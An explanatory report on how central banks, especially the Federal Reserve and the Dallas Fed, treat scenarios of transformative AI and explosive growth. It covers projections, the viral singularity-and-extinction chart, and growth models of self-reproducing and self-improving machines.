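# How central banks treat scenarios of transformative AI and explosive growth

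## Trend growth, forecasts and what explosive growth would mean

Central banks manage a country's currency and set its short-term interest rates. In most rich countries they try to hold inflation near 2 percent a year. Congress has given the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, the goals of stable prices and full employment. The Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), pursues both by moving the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans.

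To set interest rates well, officials need some idea of how fast the economy can grow, which now depends partly on artificial intelligence (AI). Central banks usually treat AI as adding a few tenths of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. A few of their articles and speeches go much further and describe an end to scarcity, unprecedented growth, or human extinction.

### Potential output, trend growth and the neutral rate

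Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. Output can exceed it for a while, because factories can add shifts and employers can outbid one another for staff, but wages and prices then rise faster. When output falls short of potential, workers and machines stand idle and inflation tends to ease. Economists can't observe potential output, so they estimate it from the size of the workforce, the stock of buildings and equipment, and productivity, which here means output per hour worked.

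Trend growth is the rate at which output or productivity grows once booms and slumps are averaged out. For a whole economy, it roughly equals the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour, and AI affects it mainly through output per hour. The American trend has been steady. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, put growth in output per person at about 1.9 percent a year since 1870. That period includes two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. Shorter stretches vary more. Paulson, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, said in a March 2026 speech that productivity growth had averaged 2.6 percent over the previous couple of years, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s.

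A central bank that misjudges potential output will set the wrong interest rate. If growth picks up because workers have become more productive, potential output has risen too, and the bank can leave rates alone. If growth picks up only because people are spending more, inflation will eventually rise, and the longer the bank waits to raise rates, the worse it will get. Paulson points out that officials cannot tell the two cases apart at the time. In the late 1990s, FOMC members expected at meeting after meeting that they would have to raise rates, but the inflation they feared never arrived. Paulson credits Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, with making the right call by holding rates steady, but adds that he could be patient because inflation was already at 2 percent.

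The neutral rate, or r*, is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy at full employment and stable inflation. A central bank's policy rate restrains spending when it is above the neutral rate and encourages spending when it is below. Paulson estimates the neutral rate at close to 3.1 percent in nominal terms, or about 1.1 percent in real terms, after subtracting inflation at the 2 percent target. Other things equal, faster productivity growth raises the neutral rate because firms see more projects worth investing in and compete for funding.

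Events in September 2026 showed how much the assessment of monetary policy depends on the neutral rate. The FOMC raised the federal funds rate to a range of 3¾ to 4 percent, well above a nominal neutral rate of 3.1 percent, so policy should have been holding the economy back. Yet in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh (2026) said he would be "hard-pressed to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive", and described the increase as removing "a dose of accommodation". Inflation partly explains this. Warsh put it at around 3.6 percent over the twelve months to August, and subtracting that from the new policy rate leaves a real rate of about 0.3 percent, below the real neutral rate of 1.1 percent. This calculation is crude, since borrowers care about future inflation. The neutral rate may also have risen, but no instrument can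 measure it.

### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast is the path a central bank publishes as its central or most likely view. The Fed's best-known example is the Summary of Economic Projections, or SEP. The members of the Fed's Board of Governors and the presidents of its regional banks (19 people when every seat is full) submit figures for output growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate each March, June, September and December. According to the Federal Reserve's *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?*, these are the values participants think most likely for the current year, the next two years and the "longer run".

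The SEP collects participants' individual projections, not a common forecast, and each participant assumes the interest-rate policy he or she thinks best. The Fed publishes the median, the full range, and a narrower range that leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections. It also plots the interest-rate projections as anonymous dots in the "dot plot", which financial markets follow closely.

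The longer-run column matters most for questions about AI. The Federal Reserve's *Guide to the Summary of Economic Projections* defines it as the rate to which a participant expects the economy to converge, "maybe in five or six years", if no further shocks occur and policy is appropriate. The guide adds that the growth figure may be read as an estimate of trend growth. A policymaker who expected AI to change the economy's growth rate permanently would have to show that in this column.

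Federal Reserve policymakers' growth projections have hardly moved. Their median projection for longer-run growth rose from 1.8 to 2.0 percent in March 2026, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*, a bulletin for traders, and was still 2.0 percent in June, according to the investment research firm Yardeni. In the St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*, a data series that begins in February 2009, the highest longer-run projection from any participant never exceeds 3.0 percent. In March 2026 the highest was 2.5 percent and the midpoint of the range was 2.1 percent, so the lowest must have been 1.7 percent. Projections for nearer years are similar. *美联储FOMC经济预期*, a Chinese news report in *Securities Times* (证券时报) on the September 2026 projections, gives median growth of 2.3 percent for 2026, 2.4 percent for 2027 and 2.2 percent for 2028.

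A participant who gave explosive growth a 5 percent chance would still submit a figure near 2 percent, because the form calls for the most likely value. These projections therefore do not show that every participant rules out explosive growth. The SEP's measures of uncertainty also rest on recent history. The Fed bases its error bands on the average size of forecasting errors over the previous 20 years, and participants judge whether uncertainty is now higher or lower than it was over that period. Participants can also mark the risks to growth as tilted upward. The Fed's published charts show how many did so, but not how much higher growth might be or what the economy would look like in that case.

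The SEP may not last in its present form. Warsh submitted no projections in June 2026, his first round as chairman (St. Louis Fed, *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026*, 2026). Saphir (2026) reported for Reuters in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that he had also begun a review of how the Fed communicates. By September, Hoffman (2026) was arguing in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* that Warsh was probably right to think the dot plot was more trouble than it was worth. The Fed still published a full set of projections that month.

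A scenario is a path worked out from stated assumptions, with no claim that it is likely. Paulson's speech contains three. In the low one, recent productivity gains turn out to be an after-effect of the pandemic, and productivity growth falls back to between 1 and 1.5 percent a year. In the medium one, AI brings a surge for three to five years, after which growth settles at about 2¼ percent, close to the average since the Second World War. In the high one, AI lifts productivity growth "noticeably" above 2¼ percent for the long term. The nominal neutral rates Paulson gives for the three are 2.5, 3.1 and 3.5 percent, respectively. She says she does not know which scenario is most likely. That answer would be no use in the SEP, but a scenario is useful without a probability because it shows what follows from its assumptions, and readers can judge for themselves how likely it is.

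Stress tests use scenarios for a narrower purpose. Supervisors choose a severe shock, such as a deep recession with a collapse in property prices, and calculate whether banks could absorb the losses and keep lending. The Fed does this every year for the largest American banks. It does not expect the recession in the test to happen, and a bank that fails cannot excuse the result by arguing that the recession is improbable.

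### What officials mean by "transformative"

In research on the long-run effects of AI, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a high standard, because income per person had barely grown for centuries before the industrial revolution. It then rose by one or two percent a year, decade after decade, and most workers left farming.

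Explosive growth is growth far faster than any frontier economy has sustained. A frontier economy already uses the best technology available, so it cannot grow by copying. Writers commonly put the threshold at 20 to 30 percent a year or more, and 30 percent is about ten times the rate at which world output has grown in recent decades. Some writers mean a fast but constant rate, while others mean a rate that keeps rising, which is called super-exponential growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) find both kinds at the top of the published range, in studies where AI replaces human labour and speeds up the discovery of new ideas. At the bottom are studies in which AI adds a few percent to output over a decade. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues attribute much of this gap to different assumptions about how capable AI will be. AI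 researchers tend to expect artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn and perform almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists base their estimates on the abilities of recent models.

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI passes human intelligence and change becomes very fast and unpredictable. One proposed route is self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The term refers to a technological event, and any growth explosion would be a consequence of it. AI could also be transformative without causing explosive growth. If an AI as important as the steam engine took seventy years to spread through the economy, it would be transformative in the strict sense even though annual growth never came near 20 percent.

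Central bankers seldom use "transformative" in its strict sense. In her speech *The AI Moment?* (2026), San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly uses "time of transformation" for both the present and the mid-1990s, when firms were investing heavily in computers. The computer boom raised annual American productivity growth by roughly one percentage point for about a decade, a valuable gain but far short of an industrial revolution. Paulson reserves "truly transformative" for her high scenario, yet the nominal neutral rate in that scenario rises only from 3.1 to 3.5 percent.

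An official's description of AI is, on its own, a poor guide to what that official expects, and a growth rate is a better one where it is given. Grand comparisons can accompany modest expectations. Axios' *Top Fed official sees "cautious optimism" in economic impact of AI* (2023) reports that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said that year that the effect on monetary policy would depend on whether AI was "just another app or something more profound". In The Decoder's *Fed governor Cook urges caution on near term AI productivity boost*, Cook likens AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but hopes only that productivity gains will help to counter inflation. The abstract that the Dallas Fed attached to Wynne and Derr's article goes much further and says AI could "drastically alter the economy in relatively short order". Their chart of American living standards to 2050 includes one line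 for a world without scarcity and another for human extinction.

### The difference in scale

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output over time. An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is a decimal (0.019 for 1.9 percent).

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years | Point of comparison |
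|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37 | 1.6 times | US output per person since 1870 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 times | Highest longer-run SEP figure since 2009 |
| 10% | 7 | 11 times | China's total output in its fastest decades |
| 20% | 3.8 | 95 times | Lower threshold for explosive growth |
| 30% | 2.6 | About 700 times | Upper threshold for explosive growth |

China's 10 percent growth came largely from adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, so even that rate has no precedent among economies at the technological frontier.

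The median projections in the September 2026 SEP imply that the American economy will grow by about 7 percent in total over 2026, 2027 and 2028. At 30 percent a year, it would more than double in the same three years. It would be roughly four to five times its starting size after five or six years, when the SEP's "longer run" begins, and each participant would have to name the steady growth rate to which it was converging.

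Even the highest longer-run growth projection in the SEP since 2009 belongs near the top of that table. The Dallas Fed's article and a few other central bank texts describe paths that belong at the bottom, or that end in extinction and so have no growth rate. Why do central bankers describe these paths when no official forecast includes them?

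## The Dallas Fed's paths for living standards to 2050

Wynne and Derr include the extreme paths on their chart because "discussions about AI sometimes include more extreme scenarios", and they set these paths aside two paragraphs later. Most of their article is about how many firms use AI, which workers gain most from it, and whether it could end the slow productivity growth of recent years.

Mark Wynne is a vice president and associate director of research at the Dallas Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks, and Lillian Derr is a research analyst there. They published the article on 24 June 2025 in Dallas Fed Economics, a series of short pieces by the bank's researchers. It ends with a note that the views are their own and should not be attributed to the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System. Fed researchers routinely include such notes, but this one matters more than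 most because many later accounts presented the chart as the Fed's own outlook.

### Four lines after 2024

The chart plots American gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything the country produces in a year divided by its population. One line shows the record from 1870 to 2024, and four coloured lines continue it to 2050.

The orange line extends the historical trend of 1.9 percent a year. Wynne and Derr explain it as a future in which AI keeps growth at its usual pace, as earlier technologies did. They point out that people once thought those technologies were at least as important as AI seems now. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* instead describes the line as growth with no AI effect.

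The green line shows the path if AI raises annual productivity growth by a modest 0.3 percentage points for a decade. Wynne and Derr say this "might be" a more reasonable scenario than the extremes.

The red line shows the benign version of the technological singularity, in which machines become smarter at an increasing rate until they can produce everything. This ends scarcity, the economists' term for people wanting more than the available workers, machines and materials can supply.

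The purple line falls to zero. In this scenario, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence in the near future, the machines "become malevolent", and humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr call this a recurring theme in science fiction, but add that scientists in the field take it seriously enough to ask for guidelines on AI development. *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains the line without malevolence. It suggests that an AI whose goals differ from human welfare might destroy civilisation as a means of reaching those goals.

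Wynne and Derr calculate the orange and green lines from a stated growth rate for each, so readers can reproduce them. The red and purple lines are sketches of what two stories might look like on a graph. Wynne and Derr mark only these two as "(hypothetical)" and give no growth rate, equation or starting year for either, so only the orange and green lines are scenarios in the strict sense.

The authors see "little empirical evidence that would prompt us to put much weight on either" sketch, although they note that economists have explored the implications of both. In November 2025 they revised the article to add three links to earlier work. Economic statistics have changed little on this point since then. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff at the Fed's Board, judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth still appears small.

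### What the modest path adds up to

Wynne and Derr put the gain from the modest path at "only a few thousand dollars" of GDP per person in 2050. A short calculation confirms this. According to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's public database, GDP per person was $85,810 in 2024. If *b* is the yearly boost from AI, written as a decimal, and it lasts ten of the 26 years to 2050, then

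GDP per person in 2050 = $85,810 × 1.019^16 × (1.019 + *b*)^10

The result is in 2024 dollars because the 1.9 percent trend excludes inflation. It is the same whenever the ten years begin, as long as they end by 2050, because the order of multiplication does not matter.

| Yearly boost for ten years | Growth during the boost | GDP per person in 2050 | Above trend | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
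| None | 1.9% | $140,000 | | |
| 0.2 points | 2.1% | $142,800 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 points | 2.2% | $144,200 | 3% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 points | 3.4% | $162,000 | 16% | 7.8 |
| 3.0 points | 4.9% | $187,000 | 34% | 15.4 |

The last column shows how much longer the unchanged trend would take to reach each path's 2050 income. With the 0.3-point boost, Americans would have an income in 2050 that they would otherwise reach about nineteen months later. Wynne and Derr reasonably describe the gain as "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

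The choice of base hardly matters. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*, which measures output in 2010 dollars, gives $66,356 for 2024. On that base the gain is about $3,200 instead of $4,200, but still 3 percent. A more important assumption is that hours worked per person stay the same, so that output per person rises as much as output per hour. If AI put many people out of work, or if people chose to work less, GDP per person would rise by less than productivity.

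The table includes a 0.2-point boost because many accounts of the chart give a different figure from the article's text. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, a column for the *Financial Times*, puts growth on the modest path at 2.1 percent for ten years, but adding the text's 0.3 points to 1.9 percent gives 2.2. Huxiu gives the boost as 0.2 points, as does Richey in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, a critical essay by a political scientist at Georgia State University. Moneywise prints 2.1 percent and 0.3 points in the same sentence. The figure 2.1 does not appear in Wynne and Derr's text, so these writers most likely took it from a label on the chart.

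The gap is most likely a mismatch between the text and the chart, which Wynne and Derr have not explained. Rounding does not easily explain it. A trend that rounds to 1.9 percent must be at least 1.85, and adding a full 0.3 gives at least 2.15, which rounds to 2.2. The sum comes to 2.1 only if the boost was a little under 0.3. Averaging does not explain the gap either, because a ten-year boost of 0.3 points raises average growth over 26 years only to about 2.0 percent. The difference is about $1,400 per person in 2050, and both versions fit "a few thousand dollars".

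### Where the 0.3 points comes from

Wynne and Derr took the 0.3 points from the bottom of a range published by economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could raise annual American productivity growth by between 0.3 and 3.0 points over the ten years after about half of businesses have adopted it. Wynne and Derr mention this condition later in their article, but for the green line they refer only to "the next decade".

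Hatzius and colleagues reached these numbers by asking which tasks in some 900 occupations AI could do. They used a seven-point scale of difficulty from O*NET, an American database of occupations. In their baseline, AI handles tasks up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. About 7 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and most find new ones that are only slightly less productive, while many other workers get more done in the same time. Together these effects add 1.5 points a year, roughly the same as the gains that followed the electric motor and the personal computer.

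They then changed one assumption at a time. The 0.3 figure comes from a case they call "much less powerful AI", in which AI never gets past level 2, where it can only "skim a short article to gather the main point". At level 6, where AI can analyse the cost of medical care across all American hospitals, the boost is 2.9 points, which they round to 3.0 for the top of the range. Slower adoption lowers the baseline boost to 0.7 points if the gains take twenty years to arrive, and to 0.5 points if they take thirty.

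Wynne and Derr call 1.5 points the "median estimate", but it is the baseline in the Goldman Sachs report, whose nine cases have a median of 1.3. More seriously, the green line uses a case that assumes weak AI. AI systems have been able to do more than skim short articles for years, so Goldman Sachs's reason for the 0.3 figure no longer applies.

A figure near 0.3 may still be sensible for other reasons. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who led the earlier work, keep 1.5 points as their baseline for productivity but expect AI to add only 0.4 points to American growth by 2034. One reason is that most firms will adopt AI slowly. Another is that the trend already includes gains from earlier waves of technology, so adding the whole AI effect on top would count some progress twice. This second objection also applies to the green line, which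 adds a boost from AI to a trend that computers, cars and electric power helped produce.

Replacing 0.3 points with a higher figure from the same range would raise the modest path considerably. The baseline would put GDP per person 16 percent above trend in 2050. The top of the range, 3.0 points, would put it 34 percent above trend, or about $47,000 more per person. Neither path would resemble the red line, which Huxiu describes as heading straight up towards $500,000 per person. Even if the 3.0-point boost lasted for all 26 years instead of ten, GDP per person would reach only about $298,000.

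A ten-year boost to growth lifts the economy onto a higher path, after which it grows at the old rate. If GDP per person instead grew 30 percent a year from 2027, it would pass $500,000 in 2034 and reach about $38 million by 2050. The economy would follow the red line only if growth stayed extraordinarily high or kept accelerating, which depends on conditions Goldman Sachs did not assume.

### What the chart leaves out

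The chart shows no path between $187,000 and the red line, although much of the serious disagreement about AI is about outcomes in that range. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to become enormously capable but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. If output per person grew at 4 percent for fifteen years and at 1.9 percent for the other eleven, it would reach about $190,000 in 2050. That is 36 percent above trend, an enormous change by historical standards.

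The second half of the article provides a basis for such a line. Wynne and Derr distinguish a one-time rise in the level of productivity from a lasting rise in its growth rate, and suggest that AI could cause a lasting rise by speeding up the discovery of new ideas. They cite 2020 research by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that researchers in many fields were becoming less productive. They contrast this with the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI model that predicts protein structures, and with Google's AI co-scientist, which is intended to help scientists form hypotheses. If AI sped up discovery enough to add one percentage point to growth for all 26 years, GDP per person would reach about $180,000 by 2050, whereas the green line covers only a boost that ends after ten years.

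The Dallas Fed also includes no path on which AI disappoints. Moneywise quotes Jim Reid, head of macro and thematic research at Deutsche Bank, on the possibility that AI turns out to be "a damp squib", with negligible productivity gains and an investment bubble that bursts or slowly deflates. Wynne and Derr read the orange line's 1.9 percent growth as depending on a steady supply of important new technologies. On that reading, if AI failed to be one of them and nothing else took its place, living standards would fall below the orange line even without extinction.

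Wynne and Derr give no probabilities. "Much weight" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand, and that difference greatly changes the average when one outcome is so extreme. If the modest path has a 99 percent chance and the path of 30 percent annual growth has a 1 percent chance, the weighted average in 2050 is about $520,000 per person, more than three times the modest path. That average is a poor guide for almost anyone's planning, since there would be a 99 percent chance that the true figure was near $144,000. But Wynne and Derr's wording is consistent with either a 1 percent chance of the extreme path or a negligible one.

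Such chances can be estimated, though only roughly. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey in which several groups of experts gave probabilities for different rates of AI progress by 2030. Their median growth forecast, allowing for all these possibilities, was 2.5 percent a year.

The text does not date the singularity either, beyond placing it in the near future. The graph has to show a specific date, though, and by Richey's account the red and purple lines leave the trend right after 2027. Wynne and Derr give no reason for that year.

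The Dallas Fed did not use a model, which would have required it to give reasons for its paths. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, calculate output, wages and unemployment up to 2030 from the share of cognitive work that AI can do. In their modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In their extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth rises to 15 percent a year. If output per person grew that fast for ten years and at 1.9 percent for the other sixteen, it would reach roughly $470,000 in 2050, close to Huxiu's figure for the singularity. A reader who thinks half of cognitive work is too much can enter a smaller share and see growth fall, but the Dallas Fed's red line has no such input to change.

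### How readers took the chart

The chart spread far beyond the usual readers of regional Fed research. Moneywise reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared it and that Reid based a note to Deutsche Bank's clients on it. After a version from the *Financial Times* went viral, Huxiu ran a headline calling it perhaps the forecast most like *The Three-Body Problem*, the Chinese science-fiction novel. Blockworks' investor newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher* suggested it might be "the greatest chart in the history of economics".

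In *AI's productivity gains are years away*, a *Fortune* report (Rogelberg, 2026), Reid cites the chart while discussing government debt. Many countries owe more than they can sustain, and the hopeful view is that an AI "productivity miracle" would let them grow out of their debt. But Reid expects firms to need years before they see the full benefits.

Some commentators gave the sketches more authority than the researchers had. Rogelberg calls the three outcomes "data" published by the Dallas Fed. Blockworks describes the researchers as "modeling" the singularity. Thornhill, in a column that jokes that extinction takes GDP to zero, also writes of a central bank modelling it and calls the modest path the researchers' "central forecast". The Dallas Fed article contains no data on a singularity and no model of one, and it gives the modest path as an example of what might be reasonable.

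Richey made the sharpest criticism, arguing that the extreme lines have no model, regression or even spreadsheet behind them and are "drawn narrative arcs", or "stories with axes". Richey thinks the Fed did harm by publishing them. People trust the Fed because it tests exciting claims against evidence, and a chart with a line labelled "Singularity: Extinction" lends that trust to a belief popular in Silicon Valley. Richey considers the orange line, and the 150 years of steady growth behind it, the chart's real lesson.

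The description of the lines is accurate, but it is less damaging than it sounds because Wynne and Derr say much the same. They call both lines hypothetical and explain in the next paragraph why they give them little weight. Economists often draw curves without data to illustrate an idea, which is fine when the text makes that clear. A long steady record also doesn't settle what comes next, since anyone who extended the trend in income per person in 1750 would have missed the industrial revolution.

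The objection is stronger against the chart alone, which is how most people saw it. The two labels Richey quotes, "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction", do not include the word "hypothetical". The sketches are on the same axes as a century and a half of measurements and two lines that anyone can recalculate, so they look like the same kind of work. Dashed lines, or a separate panel without a dollar scale, would have prevented much of the confusion.

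Thornhill used the chart to introduce a better argument, about why economists and technologists expect such different things. At a seminar at Stanford University, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, said that AI "effectively turns labour into a type of capital". He meant that firms could add digital workers as they now add machines, without waiting for the population to grow. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and has studied steam, electricity and computing, thought it was possible to reconcile the two camps. He argued that the largest gains often come from the other investments firms make around a new technology. Besiroglu's claim gives a reason for growth to accelerate, which the red line does not, and economists can put that claim into a growth model to see what else would have to be true for growth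 to accelerate.

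## What an economy would need for growth to explode

Besiroglu's claim that AI turns labour into a type of capital matters because labour is the main input that an economy cannot manufacture. Anton Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote speech at the Bank of England, described two ways around that limit: machines that reproduce themselves and machines that improve themselves. Economists have modelled both, and growth explodes in their models only under certain conditions.

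### Why growth is normally steady

An economy cannot grow indefinitely just by adding machines. A builder with one excavator and one driver gains little from a second excavator. As the number of machines per worker rises, each new machine adds less output, until all investment goes to replacing machines that wear out. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves.

Technology comes from research, and a standard equation describes how:

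dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the yearly addition to it, S is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

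growth of A = θ S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology advances, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Economists describe this as ideas "getting harder to find". Growth stays constant only if research effort keeps rising, and the growth rate then equals λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of research effort.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of these models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that this ratio is about one-third, which means research effort would have to grow 3 percent a year to raise productivity by 1 percent a year. On this view, steady growth over the past century required an ever larger research workforce, and growth will slow if the supply of new researchers runs out.

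### Machines that reproduce themselves

Suppose AI and robots could do every job in production, including building more AI and robots. New machines would no longer have to wait for workers, and output would be proportional to the stock of capital:

Y = AK

In this equation A is the output from one unit of capital, and Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then

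growth of output = sA − δ

With A = 1, investment of 25 percent of output and depreciation of 5 percent, output grows by 20 percent a year without any new ideas or extra people. But growth can explode only if A is high, which means the machines must copy themselves quickly. In a rich economy today, the capital stock is worth roughly three years of output. If self-reproducing machines had the same ratio of capital to output, A would be about one-third and growth only about 3 percent a year.

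Growth accelerates if A keeps rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), show that output then grows at *g* + sA − δ, where *g* is the growth rate of A. In the example above, if A rises by 2 percent a year, growth starts at 22 percent and reaches 47 percent after 35 years. The interest rate would also rise with A. People might respond by saving less, but Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about savers, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

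Capital can drive growth even if it is not a perfect replacement for labour. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from workers to machines when machines become relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, machines can eventually sustain growth by themselves, but if it is below 1, the shortage of workers limits growth however many machines there are. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then became explosive after about 70 years.

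Most studies estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is now at or below 1. Trammell and Korinek argue that it could rise above 1. If machines that do all human work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if they never get cheaper.

Machines would still need land, energy and minerals, which they cannot build. Natural resources now earn less than 5 percent of total income. In a model where that share is fixed at 5 percent, Trammell and Korinek find that growth stops accelerating and settles at a constant rate, equal to 20 times the growth rate of technology. Today the multiple is about 1.5. If technology kept improving at its present pace, American growth would rise from its trend of 1.9 percent a year to about 25 percent. If machines could not make up for a shortage of resources, the limit would be tighter, and output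 could grow only as fast as people or AI found ways to use resources more efficiently.

### Machines that improve themselves

AI could also take over research while people continued to do most other work. In the idea equation, S would then stand for AI systems instead of scientists. The number of AI systems depends on how many computers the economy can afford and how efficiently software uses them, and both improve with technology. If S grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes

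dA/dt = a A^(λ+φ)

where *a* is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1, which is the same as saying that the ratio λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. The estimate of one-third is far too low for that. With a constant population, growth would fade even though AI did all the research. With a growing population, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automation would raise long-run productivity growth from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half, which is a small gain for such a large change.

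They also give reasons why one-third may be too low for AI. As research has expanded, it has drawn in people with less talent for it, whereas a company could run many copies of its best model. One estimate of the ratio that allows for this decline in researchers' average talent is about three-fifths. Poor communication may also hold back large AI systems less than it does large teams of people.

The ratio also varies by field. It is about 5 for computer chips, assuming that none of the progress in chips came from advances in other industries, and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software. Progress in these two fields determines how many AI researchers the economy can run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers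 in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Automation could therefore bring a burst of rapid progress even if the ratio were too low to sustain it.

But counting researchers in this way treats quantity as a substitute for ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Extra copies of an AI system can do more of the tasks it can already do, but they do not help with tasks it cannot do.

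### Infinite output in finite time

When λ + φ is greater than 1, it is convenient to write it as 1 + ε, where ε measures how strongly better technology speeds up further improvement:

dA/dt = a A^(1+ε)

Suppose that the workforce is constant and output is proportional to A. If growth starts at a rate g₀, solving the equation gives

growth after *t* years = g₀ / (1 − ε g₀ t)

The denominator reaches zero after 1/(ε g₀) years, and output becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. If growth starts at 2 percent and ε is 0.5, the singularity comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. If growth starts at 5 percent and ε is 1, it comes after 20 years.

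| Slow case: year | Growth | Output | Fast case: year | Growth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 10 | 10% | 2 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 15 | 20% | 4 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 18 | 50% | 10 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 19.8 | 500% | 100 |

In the slow case, growth is still only 2.5 percent after twenty years, which a central bank would struggle to distinguish from a run of good luck.

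This kind of acceleration would not produce the Dallas Fed's red line, which leaves the trend right after 2027. If growth were 1.9 percent in 2027, ε would have to be about 2.3 for output to become infinite by 2050. Even then, output per person would be only about 8 percent above trend in 2038. To leave the trend right away, output would need a sudden jump in growth, which might happen if AI took over most production within a few years.

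No economy can produce an infinite amount in a year, because energy and materials are finite. A model that gives an infinite answer has left out whatever would slow growth first, so it stops describing the economy some time before the date it gives. That date is also very sensitive to ε. If growth starts at 2 percent, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the date from 100 years away to 500, and at ε = 0 there is no such date. The equation therefore gives a reason to expect acceleration if its assumptions hold, but it cannot be used to date a singularity.

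Trammell and Korinek note that human population growth sped up over a million years, arguably along roughly the curve that this equation produces. If extended, that curve would have reached an infinite population, but birth rates fell in the twentieth century.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck, or weak link, is a task that is hard to automate and therefore limits how fast total output can grow. Take an economy that produces only houses, using two tasks, design and construction. Let its output be

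Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

where X₁ is the amount of design work and X₂ the amount of construction work. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes design work ten times as plentiful, output rises to 1.82. At a hundred times it is 1.98, and at a million times it is still just under 2. Designs are now practically free, but someone still has to build the houses.

If all the designers retrained as builders and were as good as the existing ones, construction work would double and output could approach 4, but it would still level off.

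The ceiling on output is much higher if AI can do more of the work. If the automated tasks had 95 percent of the weight in the formula instead of half, automating them without limit would multiply output by 20. An economy that did this in ten years would grow by an average of about 35 percent a year. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against infinite output but a weaker one against a decade of explosive growth.

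Computing is the main historical evidence for bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues calculate that computers had become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not accelerated. Power plants had become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Charles Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s without being 100 million times more productive. He still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, with weak links slowing the acceleration.

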